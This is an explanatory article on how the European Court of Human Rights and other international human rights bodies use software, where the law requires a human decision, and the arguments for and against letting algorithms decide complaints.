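# Fully Automated and Semi-Automated Decisions in International Human Rights Courts

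## How human rights complaints are decided and which steps can be automated

International human rights courts and committees examine complaints from people who say a state has violated a human rights treaty. Many of these bodies receive more complaints than their members can examine quickly, and some have turned to software for help. The programs in use or under discussion range from automatically filled letter templates to language models that summarise complaints for lawyers. All of this is usually called automated decision-making, although much of the software only prepares decisions that people then make.

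### The courts and committees

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that now binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Each state has one judge on the Court. About 750 people work in its Registry, according to the Court's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). These permanent staff receive complaints, prepare files and draft decisions for the judges. Other bodies call such staff a secretariat. People who say that a member state has violated their rights can apply directly to the Court after the national courts have made a final decision, and the state must comply with the Court's judgment.

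The Americas and Africa each have a commission and a court. In the Americas, a complaint goes first to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in Washington, which can refer it to the Inter-American Court in San José, Costa Rica, if the state has accepted that court's jurisdiction. The African Commission is in Banjul, the Gambia, and the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights is in Arusha, Tanzania. Individuals can apply directly to the African Court only if the state concerned has made a declaration allowing it, and few states have.

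The UN treaty bodies are committees of independent experts, each monitoring one UN human rights treaty. Eight can currently examine individual complaints. Their members serve part-time, and staff of the UN human rights office in Geneva prepare the files. The committees' findings, usually called "views", do not bind a state the way a court judgment does. The committees also have backlogs.

### One complaint from registration to remedy

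Complaints go through broadly the same stages everywhere, so one invented complaint to the European Court of Human Rights can illustrate them. Suppose Andrei spends eight months awaiting trial in a two-person cell with five other prisoners. He complains about the overcrowding, and also says that guards beat him one night and that the prosecutor refused to investigate. The national courts, up to the highest, reject both claims.

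**Registration.** Andrei fills in the European Court of Human Rights' application form and posts it with copies of the national decisions. The Court requires a complete application within four months of the final national decision, and its *Apply to the Court* states that a fax does not stop this period from running. Registry staff enter the file in a database and check it against Rule 47 of the Rules of Court, which lists what an application must contain. If a required document is missing, the Registry can close the file without a judge. It closed 8,300 files administratively in 2025, according to the Court's *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). Of these, 93% were closed for breaches of Rule 47 and the rest because the applicant missed the Registry's time limit for sending the form.

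**Admissibility.** A Registry lawyer reads the file and chooses a route for it. A complaint must meet certain conditions before the Court examines its substance. Andrei must, for instance, have used the remedies available at home and applied in time. His complaint must also not be "manifestly ill-founded", a label for complaints that show no arguable violation. Applying that label requires some view of the substance.

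Clearly inadmissible complaints go to a single judge, whose rejection is final. Registry officials explained in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026), the record of a May 2026 meeting on the Court's use of technology, that the lawyer prepares the proposed rejection in a dedicated software module and that it is then checked before it reaches the judge. A single judge may not handle complaints against the state that nominated them. The European Court of Human Rights' *List of Single Judges appointed by the President under Rule 27A* (2026) therefore assigns complaints against Italy to the judge from Monaco, and those against Russia and Ukraine to the judge from Denmark.

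If Andrei had complained only of overcrowding, his file would probably have gone to a committee of three judges. Committees handle repetitive complaints that the Court can decide by applying settled rulings, and the Registry has software modules for these complaints too. The alleged beating involves disputed facts, so the lawyer sends the file to a Chamber of seven judges.

**Notice to the state.** The lawyer drafts a statement of the facts and a list of questions for the government. The Chamber, or the judge who presides over its Section (the larger group of judges it belongs to), decides whether to send them. The government replies, and Andrei comments on the reply. Many cases end at this stage. In 2025, the Court struck out 1,074 applications after a friendly settlement, in which the state usually pays an agreed sum.

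**Merits and remedy.** The merits are the question of whether the state violated the treaty. One of the seven judges acts as rapporteur, a Registry lawyer helps prepare the draft judgment, and all seven judges deliberate and vote. They usually rule on admissibility in the same judgment. If they find a violation, they can award Andrei money, which the Convention calls just satisfaction. The Registry proposes an amount and the judges set the final one. Either party then has three months to ask for a referral to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, and a panel of judges accepts or refuses the request, as described in the European Court of Human Rights' *Judicial formations*. Once the judgment is final, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, monitors whether the state pays and changes its prisons.

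Registry staff both prepare and make the decisions at registration and in the first sorting of files, although a single judge who does not reject a complaint can pass it on to a committee or a Chamber. From admissibility onwards, Registry lawyers prepare the cases and judges decide them.

Software can be used at any of these points. Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer list six functions for it in Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025). In Andrei's case, content capture would turn his paper form into searchable text. An if-then calculation would count the days since the last national decision. A decision tree would take a new Registry lawyer through the admissibility conditions in order and suggest precedents. Summarisation and translation software would shorten his account and put it into English or French. Similarity clustering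 would find other complaints about the same prison. The sixth function, prediction, would estimate whether the Court is likely to find a violation, and is the only one that offers an answer to the merits question.

### The workload in Strasbourg

The Court received 31,800 applications in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. It decided 38,573 and had 53,450 pending at the end of the year, down from 60,350. The figures for applications received include only those that the Registry has allocated to a judge or group of judges, so they exclude the 8,300 files that the Registry closed administratively.

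Single judges made 27,488 of the 2025 decisions, or 71%. The Court has 46 judges, so it decides about 840 applications per judge a year, and each judge handles more than that on average because three or seven judges sit together in some cases. No judge could read that many files in full, so judges already rely on the Registry's preparation. Any software that changes this preparation affects most of what they see.

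The European Court of Human Rights' backlog grew again in 2026. Between January and October the Court allocated 33,550 applications, more than in the whole of 2025, and decided 26,894, according to its *Statistics* (2026). On 31 October it had 59,800 pending, which cancelled nearly all of the previous year's reduction. The growth is in committee cases, which rose from 38,300 to 46,600 while Chamber and Grand Chamber cases fell from 9,300 to 7,300. Committees deal mainly with repetitive complaints, where standard forms and automatic drafting save the most time.

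Much of the pressure comes from complaints against Türkiye. Hasan Bakırcı, a senior Registry official, told the Council of Europe meeting in May that the Court had received about 130,000 of them since 2016, the year of the attempted coup there. He said a new wave of complaints about the mass dismissal of civil servants had brought some 10,000 more since January, and he expected 15,000 to 20,000 by the end of the year. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey tops ECtHR docket with 23,050 pending applications* reported from the Court's figures that 23,050 of the 56,800 complaints pending at the end of May, or 40.6%, were against Türkiye.

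Bakırcı credited software with part of the Court's ability to cope, but he also thought new procedures could not be enough on their own. Repetitive complaints keep arriving until states fix the underlying problem. Faster processing shortens the Court's queue, but it does not relieve the prison overcrowding that leads Andrei and his cellmates to complain.

### Full and semi-automation

In a **fully automated decision**, software decides the outcome, which takes legal effect without any human acting on that particular case. In a **semi-automated decision**, software recommends an outcome, which a human may accept, reject or modify before it takes effect.

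The person who accepts or refuses a program's recommendation need not be a judge. The abstract of Fikfak and Helfer's longer article, *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication* (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI), also lists treaty body members and registry or secretariat lawyers. If a program proposes closing Andrei's file because a page is missing, and a member of the Registry confirms the proposal, the decision is semi-automated even though no judge took part. Whether the law requires a judge at that point is a separate question.

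The test can be hard to apply. Suppose that the Registry asks Andrei for a completed form by 1 June, and that a program closes every file for which no form has reached the database by then. The decision to close his file is fully automated, even though the program may be only a few lines long and predicts nothing, because the people who wrote the rule were thinking of files in general and nobody looked at his. If the mail room scanned his form under the wrong number, the program closes his file anyway. A human act should count only if it could have changed the result. Someone probably typed the deadline into the database, but that person had no outcome to accept or refuse. Andrei can send the form again, but the four-month period may have run out by then.

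Judgments that cover many applications raise a different difficulty. In 2025 committees delivered 622 judgments covering 5,985 applications, nearly ten for each judgment. Courts joined similar cases long before they had computers, so the practice is not in itself automation. But if Andrei complained only of overcrowding, a program might draft one judgment for forty prisoners, with a table of names, dates and sums in which he is row 23. The three judges who approve the draft could change row 23, so the decision is formally semi-automated. If nobody compares that row with his file after the program fills it in, however, the judges approve only the batch, and his outcome takes effect exactly as the program left it. A Registry lawyer who checks each row before the draft reaches the judges would satisfy the test, even if the judges read only the text above the table. An outsider cannot tell from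 the signature alone whether anyone checked the row.

A summary can determine the outcome of a case without recommending anything. Suppose a language model condenses Andrei's thirty pages into one and leaves out the beating. The Registry lawyer reads a routine complaint about overcrowding and sends it to a committee, which awards a standard sum. Humans made every decision, but nobody examined the most serious allegation. Fikfak raised this risk at the Council of Europe meeting and wanted courts to ask, before they adopt a tool, whether it might narrow human assessment by failing to provide all the facts. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) used data about migration and asylum systems to argue that current legal categories fail to capture the variety of software that assists human decision-makers. It is safer to treat a summary as a recommendation about which facts matter,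 because a lawyer who relies on it accepts that recommendation and can reject it only by opening the original file.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

Programs can be classified by how they work, separately from whether a human reviews their output before it affects the outcome. **Rule-based automation** is software that follows rules written in advance and learns nothing from data. **Machine learning** is software whose behaviour is fitted to examples, including the language models behind chatbots. The Strasbourg Registry makes nearly the same distinction between "automation", which follows predefined rules, and "artificial intelligence", which can perform tasks that usually require human intelligence. Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz, who directs the Registry's filtering and support services, added that many products sold as artificial intelligence are automation in this sense.

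Most of the Court's established tools for handling cases also belong there. Its staff have more than 2,300 templates and macros in 40 languages. A member of the Registry answers a series of on-screen questions, and the answers determine which passages appear in the letter or report. Anyone who doubts a passage can look up the rule that inserted it. The system produced over 155,000 letters in 2024.

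With machine learning, there is no such rule to consult. The Court's translators have tested neural translation software since 2022, and Ryngielewicz reported that it handles simple texts correctly but renders concepts from the case law imprecisely or inconsistently. No written instruction causes these errors, so a translator has to find them by comparing the translation with the original.

Either kind of software can be fully or semi-automated, as four versions of Andrei's case illustrate:

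| | Fully automated | Semi-automated |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based automation** | A timer closes his file when no form arrives by the deadline. | A template drafts a rejection from a lawyer's answers, and a single judge adopts or refuses it. |
| **Machine learning** | A program trained on past rulings rejects his complaint and sends him the letter. | A language model suggests which Convention rights his complaint concerns, and a lawyer corrects the list. |

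Even simple technology can fully automate a decision. Norway was calculating housing benefits this way as early as 1972, without machine learning. Some machine learning systems also run without human involvement but decide nothing of legal weight. Austrian courts use language-processing software to allocate incoming documents fully automatically, according to an overview that the German judge Jan Spoenle gave at the Council of Europe meeting. The software identifies the case number and the type of proceedings but does not rule on claims.

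The Court's annual report describes its work on artificial intelligence as strictly administrative and organisational, with no role in decision-making. The plans that Ryngielewicz set out in May 2026 may not fully fit that description. An online application form will eventually use artificial intelligence to summarise cases, translate them and classify the complaints they contain. A second project, the Case Processing Gateway, will collect the data needed to assign each new case to a single judge, a committee or a Chamber, and the Registry expects to automate at least part of that process soon with artificial intelligence tools now under development. For the online form, Ryngielewicz said that a lawyer would check the data against the file and define the complaints before anything reaches a judge, which would keep the process semi-automated. But classifying a complaint is administrative only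 if the label does not affect the result, and in Andrei's case the label determines whether three judges apply a settled ruling about cell space or seven judges examine who beat him.

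## Whether the law requires a human to decide

None of the treaties that created the human rights courts and committees mentions software. Their drafters assumed that people would decide complaints, and wrote rules about who those people should be, how many must sit together and when they must give reasons. Some of these rules do not allow a program to decide. Others only reflect the drafters' assumption, and a court could comply with them while a program did most of the work on a case. Later laws on data protection and artificial intelligence deal with automated decisions directly, but they bind states, companies and national courts rather than the international bodies.

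### Judges and Registry staff under the European Convention

Under Article 21 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), judges must have a high moral character and either qualify for high judicial office or be legal experts of recognised competence. They sit in their individual capacity and may not do anything that would compromise their independence. Each state nominates three candidates for its seat, and the Council's Parliamentary Assembly elects one of them under Article 22. A program cannot be a candidate and so cannot be a judge, but this does not determine how much of the work a judge must do in person.

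Article 26 lists the formations in which the Court considers cases, from the single judge to the Grand Chamber. Under Article 27, a single judge may declare an individual application inadmissible or strike it out where this is possible "without further examination". The power to reject an application therefore belongs to a judge, and every formation listed in Article 26 includes at least one. If a program rejected Andrei's complaint and sent him the letter by itself, nobody with the power to reject the complaint would have done so.

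The history of the single judge supports this reading. Before Protocol No. 14 created the position, the smallest formation that could reject an application was a committee of three judges, who had to be unanimous. Replacing the three judges with one took an amending treaty that every member state had to ratify. The judges adopt the Court's procedural rules, but they could not have made that change by amending those rules, so it would be odd if they could now remove the last judge that way.

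Under Article 24, rapporteurs from the Registry assist a judge who sits alone, under the authority of the Court's President. The official explanatory report on Protocol No. 14 adds that the decision remains the sole responsibility of the judge. The states thus accepted that a judge could reject a complaint after somebody else had prepared the file. Arguably, a program that proposes the rejection only takes over some of this preparation. But it would be hard to read "rapporteur" as covering a program that replaced the rapporteur altogether, because a rapporteur works under the President's authority and can answer a judge's questions about the file.

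Nothing in Article 24 prevents a rapporteur from using a program, and the Article leaves the Registry's functions and organisation to the Rules of Court. If the rapporteur checks the program's proposal before it reaches the judge, this use seems compatible with the text. It is unclear how closely the rapporteur or the judge must check the proposal. The phrase "without further examination" implies that some examination has already taken place, but the Convention does not specify who must carry it out or how thorough it must be.

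The Convention provides the least support for requiring a human decision at registration. Articles 26 and 27 apply to applications that reach a judge, and the files that the Registry closes administratively never reach one. The Registry's power to close them comes from the Rules of Court, and no article of the Convention expressly requires a judge, or any human, to look at a file first. The Court could probably let a program close incomplete files by changing its own rules. The best objection under the Convention would be that Article 34 gives individuals the right to apply to the Court, and that this right would be worth little if a mislabelled scan could end a case. However, Article 34 does not prescribe a method for checking forms.

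Article 45 requires reasons for judgments and for decisions on admissibility, but not for every step. For example, the panel that considers requests for referral to the Grand Chamber can refuse one without explanation, and a letter about a missing page is not a decision on admissibility. Where the Court must give reasons, the Article does not specify who must write them.

Software already assembles some of these reasons. Ryngielewicz explained in the Council of Europe presentations that a Registry lawyer examines an application complaint by complaint and enters the results in the single-judge module, which produces a decision with fairly detailed but standardised grounds. These can count as the judge's reasons, because a lawyer selected them for the case and the judge adopted them. Suppose instead that a model trained on past rulings rated Andrei's complaint as hopeless, and a second program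 then wrote a paragraph about remedies he had failed to use. The paragraph might be legally correct, but it would not explain why he lost. Article 45 arguably forbids this, since reasons invented afterwards are not the basis for the decision, although its wording requires only that the Court give reasons.

### Members of the UN committees

The UN treaty bodies have similar rules. Article 28 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires the 18 members of the Human Rights Committee to be nationals of states that have joined the Covenant and persons of high moral character with recognised competence in human rights. The states elect them, and they serve in their personal capacity. Before taking office, each member solemnly declares that they will act impartially and conscientiously. A program has no nationality and cannot make this declaration. The committees on torture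 and on discrimination against women also consist of elected experts who serve in their personal capacity.

Under the Covenant's first Optional Protocol, which allows individuals to complain, the Committee itself considers complaints and forwards its views. Twelve members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. Software therefore cannot adopt views, just as it cannot deliver a judgment in Strasbourg. Unlike Article 45 of the European Convention, the Protocol does not require reasons, but the Committee gives them in practice.

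Article 5 of the Protocol requires the Committee to consider complaints in the light of all the written information that the individual and the state have made available to it. This requirement could matter more as summarising tools spread. If the members saw only a one-page summary that omitted the beating in Andrei's case, they would not have met it. The same would be true if a member of staff had written the summary, and part-time members have long relied on drafts by the secretariat. Article 5 gives applicants a good argument that relevant information must reach the members, but it does not require humans to extract that information.

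### The claimed right to a human judge

Article 6 of the European Convention entitles people to a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal in cases about their civil rights or a criminal charge against them, and Article 14 of the Covenant contains a similar guarantee. Both articles bind states. Article 1 of the Convention obliges the member states to secure its rights to everyone within their jurisdiction, and Article 34 allows complaints only against them. Neither the Strasbourg Court nor the UN committees are parties to the treaties they apply. Andrei could therefore complain to Strasbourg if a French court closed his case by timer and he had tried the French remedies, but he would have no court to complain to if the Strasbourg Court closed it that way.

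Fair-trial guarantees therefore apply to the international bodies only by analogy. The analogy has some force, because a court that condemns a practice in national courts can hardly adopt it without losing authority. In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), the Court found a violation of Article 6 because France's Court of Cassation had insisted on electronic filing without considering the practical obstacles the applicant faced on the official platform. If a timer in Strasbourg closed Andrei's file because of a scanning error, the closure would be excessively formalistic in a similar way.

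But the Strasbourg Court does not follow every rule it enforces against states. For example, it decides nearly all its cases on paper, although Article 6 normally entitles a party to an oral hearing before at least one national court. Fikfak told the Council of Europe meeting that replacing judges' discretionary decisions with artificial intelligence would be "highly problematic" under the letter and spirit of the Convention, because an independent and impartial tribunal must decide. The text that applies to the Court's own decisions is mainly in the Convention's articles on judges and formations, while Article 6 is relevant as an expression of the Convention's spirit.

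It is also unclear whether a "tribunal" has to be human. Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, argues that states respect the right to an independent and impartial tribunal only if people can take their case to a human judge, and she urged states to guarantee this. She wrote as the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert who reports to the UN's political bodies. The judges she consulted agreed that artificial intelligence (AI) must never replace a human in making final decisions. Some thought that only a human verdict could protect a defendant's dignity, and others that AI systems cannot reason and so cannot give reasoned decisions.

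Satterthwaite's report carries weight because she is the UN's expert on the subject, but it does not bind states or courts. She derived the requirement from the existing right to a fair trial and cited no case in which a court had recognised such a requirement. She relied on the Human Rights Committee's 2007 general comment on Article 14 for the point that the right to an impartial tribunal is absolute, but that comment does not discuss machines.

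In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (2026), Farooqui, a law professor at the University of Sharjah, reached the same conclusion from the Convention's history. He argued that non-human judges were science fiction in 1950, so the drafters assumed judges would be human and had no need to write the requirement down. He also drew on Marcin Górski, who doubts that an algorithm can be independent of the people who program or train it. Górski's point seems stronger than the historical one. The Strasbourg Court interprets the Convention as a living instrument, in the light of present conditions, so an assumption made in 1950 need not limit what a tribunal can be today. The text of Article 6, however, requires independence, and a state that trained its own algorithmic judge would have trouble showing that the judge was independent.

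No case has yet required the Court to choose. The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written mainly for government officials, reports 160 systems in use or on trial in the justice systems of Europe and other participating countries, but no known fully automated decision-making without human supervision in Europe.

Even those who accept a right to a human decision disagree about what it requires. Farooqui defines it as a right to have final determinations "made or superintended by human judicial officers". Three judges who approve a batch of forty cases have arguably superintended every decision in it, even if none of them has read a particular case. In 2021 the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which Farooqui quotes, took a stricter position. It wanted to stop judges delegating any part of their decision-making power to an AI tool,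 and it wanted a human judge at every stage of the proceedings.

Satterthwaite herself found it extremely difficult to separate tools that only assist judges from those that interfere in decisions. She thought that keeping a human in the loop would often not be enough to ensure that the judge had decided independently. If the right applied in Strasbourg, it would bar programs from rejecting complaints on their own, which Article 27 already does. Lawyers would still disagree about how much help a judge can accept.

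### Whether a new human right is emerging

Another approach treats the human decision as a right in itself, which would cover decisions by welfare offices and banks as well as courts. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Yuval Shany (2023), a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, examined how lawmakers and campaigners had justified new human rights. He found three elements: moral claims, an analysis of the problem the right would address, and broad political support. He then looked for the same elements in the arguments for a right to a human decision.

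Shany acknowledges that these criteria are mostly descriptive. They help predict whether a proposed right will gain full legal recognition, but they cannot show that it deserves recognition, because a bad idea could also attract moral claims and political support.

In a December 2023 blog post, *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany wrote that lawmakers had made many moral claims, about matters such as dignity and accountability, and had pointed to the rapid spread and uncertain effects of artificial intelligence. Shany also found laws limiting automated decisions in several regions. A French statute of 1978 banned certain decisions about human conduct that relied solely on automated profiling, and the EU adopted a version of the rule in 1995. China's 2021 law on personal information lets people reject a decision made solely by automated means if it significantly affects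 their rights and interests. An African Union treaty with a similar right, joined by 15 states, took effect in 2023.

However, lawmakers had seldom cited broad international support as a reason for the right to a human decision, so the case for it departed from the usual pattern. Shany expected this to change as more countries adopted such laws. He concluded that the right was "well on its way" to recognition.

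The right's content was also still changing. Some laws ban certain automated decisions, others let people opt out, and others only let them appeal. With a right to opt out, Andrei could insist on a human from the start, but a right of appeal would help him only after a program had rejected him. The Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, Convention 108+, protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing only if nobody has taken their views into account, which is less than the name of the right suggests. When Shany wrote, 31 states had ratified the treaty, and it needed 38 to take effect.

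Shany includes international organisations among the bodies that might owe duties under the new right. If states recognised it in that form, it could apply to a court's registry directly instead of by analogy. But he finds the right hard to derive from existing ones such as due process, and thinks it would have to be a new human right. Satterthwaite, by contrast, reads the existing right to a fair trial as requiring a human judge. On that reading, Article 14 already binds the states that have joined the Covenant to provide one, whereas they would still have to accept a new right.

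### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-developed rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The software does not have to learn from data, so a timer that closed Andrei's file could meet these conditions as easily as a neural network.

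Under the exceptions to Article 22, an organisation may use automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin and political opinions, which many human rights complaints contain. Data protection law would allow a parliament to authorise its courts to automate some decisions, although the constitution or Article 6 of the Convention might still prevent it.

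An organisation can try to get around the word "solely" by letting a program work out the answer, having an employee press the last button and calling the result a human decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders scores predicting how likely people are to repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The person asked SCHUFA for details of the data it held and asked it to delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

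The judges rejected this argument. They held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. They gave "decision" a broad meaning and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. They also reasoned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the borrower could not obtain the relevant information from the agency that had calculated the score, and the lender generally would not have it. The judges added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

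Under this reasoning, a recommendation can count as a decision if whoever receives it relies on it strongly enough. The lender in SCHUFA was presumably free to ignore the score, like the human in a semi-automated decision, but the score still counted as the decision. Suppose that a program rated new applications in Strasbourg, and that single judges rejected 99% of those it rated as hopeless. A judge would have approved every rejection, but under the reasoning in SCHUFA the rating might already be the decision.

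But a high rate of agreement is, on its own, weak evidence that judges depend on the program. If the program selected only complaints that had arrived years after the deadline, careful judges would agree with it nearly every time. To show dependence, one would need to know whether the judges checked the dates themselves and what they did when the program was wrong. The judgment gives no method for finding this out. It also concerned a score that one company passed to another, with no one in the position of a Registry lawyer checking the file in between.

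It is even less certain whether the rule applies to summaries. A lawyer may rely on a summary as heavily as the lender relied on SCHUFA's score, but a summary contains no score or recommendation. The EU Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly enough that it could include a summary, but its ruling dealt only with a probability value.

None of this binds the European Court of Human Rights. The data protection regulation is EU law, while the Court belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate organisation. Of the Council's 46 member states, 19 are outside the EU. The Court sits in France, but the Council's immunities protect it from enforcement there, and the EU's Court of Justice has no authority over it. SCHUFA is useful to the Court as a way to test whether a human decision is genuine, but the Court need not adopt it.

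### Rules on artificial intelligence in courts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates judicial AI systems more directly, without banning them. It classifies as high-risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Suppliers must manage the risks and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and courts that use it must assess its effects on fundamental rights. Systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt from this classification. According to the preamble, final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not create a duty of its own.

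The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Spoenle's slides at the Council of Europe meeting in May 2026 gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law has since postponed the duties for this category to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act binds suppliers on the EU market and those who use the systems in the EU, including national courts. It does not bind the Strasbourg Court, although a company that sold the Court a system might still have to meet a supplier's duties.

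The Council of Europe has its own treaty on the subject, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Committee of Ministers adopted it in May 2024, and ten parties, including the EU and the United States, signed it when it opened that September, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Satterthwaite put the number of signatory countries at 16 in July 2025. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members, and binds only the parties that have ratified it.

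Parties to the Framework Convention must keep the use of artificial intelligence consistent with their human rights obligations. They must also seek to ensure that its use does not undermine democratic institutions, including judicial independence and access to justice. Neither duty expressly requires a human judge. Only states and the EU can join, so the treaty cannot bind the Court, although the Court's parent organisation drafted it.

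The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body that advises on how courts work, gives more specific guidance. Under its guidelines on generative artificial intelligence, which Spoenle presented in May, judicial power belongs exclusively to judges, and courts should not delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative systems. Judges should also be able to opt out of receiving these systems' suggestions. Because the advice covers legal reasoning, it would affect the drafting of judgments as well as the final vote. The guidelines are non-binding recommendations to courts and cover only software that generates content, so they would not apply to a timer or a simple program that sorts complaints by type.

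The Court also has its own guidelines. In Ryngielewicz's summary, human supervision is essential, and artificial intelligence must assist judicial decision-making, not replace it. Applications must be explainable and traceable, and the Court will regularly review their performance and risks. It does not allow its data to be stored outside France or Europe, or used for training outside the Court. Judges help shape the strategy, and the Registry consults them as it develops its projects.

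These guidelines are the only ones in this group that apply to the Court's own staff, but they are an internal policy that the Court can change without asking the member states. If a program had effectively decided an applicant's complaint, the applicant could cite the guidelines in a letter but could not enforce them before another court.

The guidelines cover only what the Court calls artificial intelligence, not rule-based automation. They also protect "judicial" decision-making, whereas the Registry closes incomplete files administratively. A timer could therefore close Andrei's file without anyone having looked at his case and still comply with the guidelines.

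### Settled law and inference

The law is settled on who makes the final decision. A program cannot be a judge or a committee member, and in Strasbourg only a judge or a group of judges can reject or uphold an application that has reached them. The Court must also give reasons when it rules on admissibility or the merits. A program therefore cannot finally reject Andrei's complaint as manifestly ill-founded or find that the guards beat him, however accurate it is. The judges could not allow this by changing their own rules, because it would require the states to amend the Convention.

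How much a judge must do before adopting a program's proposal can only be inferred. Article 27 implies that somebody has examined the complaint, and the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that a judge's approval means little if the judge almost always follows the program without checking. A right to a human judge would strengthen both arguments, but that right depends on Satterthwaite's interpretation of existing law, and the broader right to a human decision depends on Shany's prediction about future law.

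The legal basis for requiring a human decision is weakest at registration, where the Convention does not expressly require one and the Court's guidelines do not cover simple automation. A program that closed files with missing pages might well be lawful. The argument for human review at this stage therefore has to rest mainly on the harm a mistake would do, since an error could end Andrei's case as finally as a single judge's decision could.

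## The arguments for and against letting an algorithm decide

The member states could amend the Convention to let a program reject complaints, and the Court may not need an amendment to let a program reject them at registration. Whether the states should allow it is a moral and practical question. Most writing on the subject concerns national courts and welfare offices, where people can often speak to the decision-maker and appeal afterwards, so the arguments do not always fit a court that decides from written documents and whose decisions cannot be appealed.

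### The case for full automation

Delay is the most pressing reason to automate. At the end of 2025, the Strasbourg Court's queue would have taken nearly 17 months to clear at that year's pace. Less urgent complaints can take longer than that, because the Court gives priority to urgent ones. A program could go through the whole queue in days. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, and the Court regularly finds that states have violated this right. If Andrei waits four years for a ruling on his cell, he will probably have left it by then, and other prisoners will have spent those years in the same conditions.

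This is a good argument for preparing cases faster, but a weaker one for removing humans from the decision. Dropping the single judge's approval of the Registry's proposed rejections would save little time unless the judge checks them thoroughly, in which case applicants would lose a real safeguard. The largest saving would come from replacing the Registry lawyer who reads the file, but that lawyer is the person most likely to notice the beating, and a faster decision hardly helps an applicant whose case is wrongly rejected. Another article in the symposium to which Fikfak and Helfer contributed (Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes automating routine tasks as attractive to a court with this caseload, but raises the question of what efficiency means from a human rights perspective.

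The second argument is that human judges are inconsistent and biased. Buckland, a former British justice secretary who also sat as a part-time criminal judge, collected some of the evidence in *AI, Judges and Judgement*. In one study of American asylum cases, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Other researchers have linked judges' decisions to the weather and to local sports results. Another study found that judges were more lenient after a meal, although critics object that the cases did not come up in random order. If such differences exist in Strasbourg, Andrei's chances could depend on which judge receives his file, whereas a program would apply the same standard to everyone.

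None of these studies measured single judges in Strasbourg. The same Registry prepares their files with the same templates, which probably reduces the differences between judges. Software is also less consistent than the argument assumes. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, points out that rule-based systems give the same output for the same input, but language models can vary. The same model could therefore answer two identical complaints differently, unless the Court configured it to prevent this.

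Langford (2020) argues in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* that critics of automated judging should compare the program with the people who actually decide cases. Critics often compare it with an ideal judge instead. They also call algorithms black boxes, but Langford replies that human decision-making is a black box too, influenced by prejudice, custom, laziness and error. He wants reformers to minimise the danger whether it comes from machines or people. He also sees public administration as already a form of technology, a mixture of rules, institutions and spaces in which humans are only one element. The Strasbourg Registry, which uses thousands of templates and macros, fits this description well.

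On this view, the Court should ask which arrangement wrongs fewer people. Suppose that judges wrongly reject 200 complaints a year, and that a program would wrongly reject only 100, including 60 that judges would have let through. Under Langford's approach, the Court should prefer the program. He contrasts this with what he calls the classic human rights approach of Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, under which efficiency improvements must not make any individual worse off. The program fails this test because those 60 complainants would be worse off. A human rights court has some reason to prefer Alston's approach, since it exists partly to stop states from sacrificing individuals for the general good. However, Alston's approach does not explain why the Court should go on rejecting the 160 valid complaints that only judges would reject.

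Langford does not recommend automated judges. He thinks the criticisms deserve a full hearing and asks critics to support them with evidence. Others have gone further. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, trace the idea to Anthony D'Amato, a human rights scholar who speculated in 1977 that computers might replace judges and that the law might then seem more impartial. D'Amato assumed that somebody had first made the law completely determinable, which nobody has done. In 2019 Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued that people should in principle accept an AI judge if its opinions were as persuasive as those of human judges. He thought it should be at least as fair as they are but need not be perfectly fair. Aziz Huq, another American law professor, doubts that people should have a right to a human decision, and describes the effects of judicial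 discretion as "dismaying and socially destructive".

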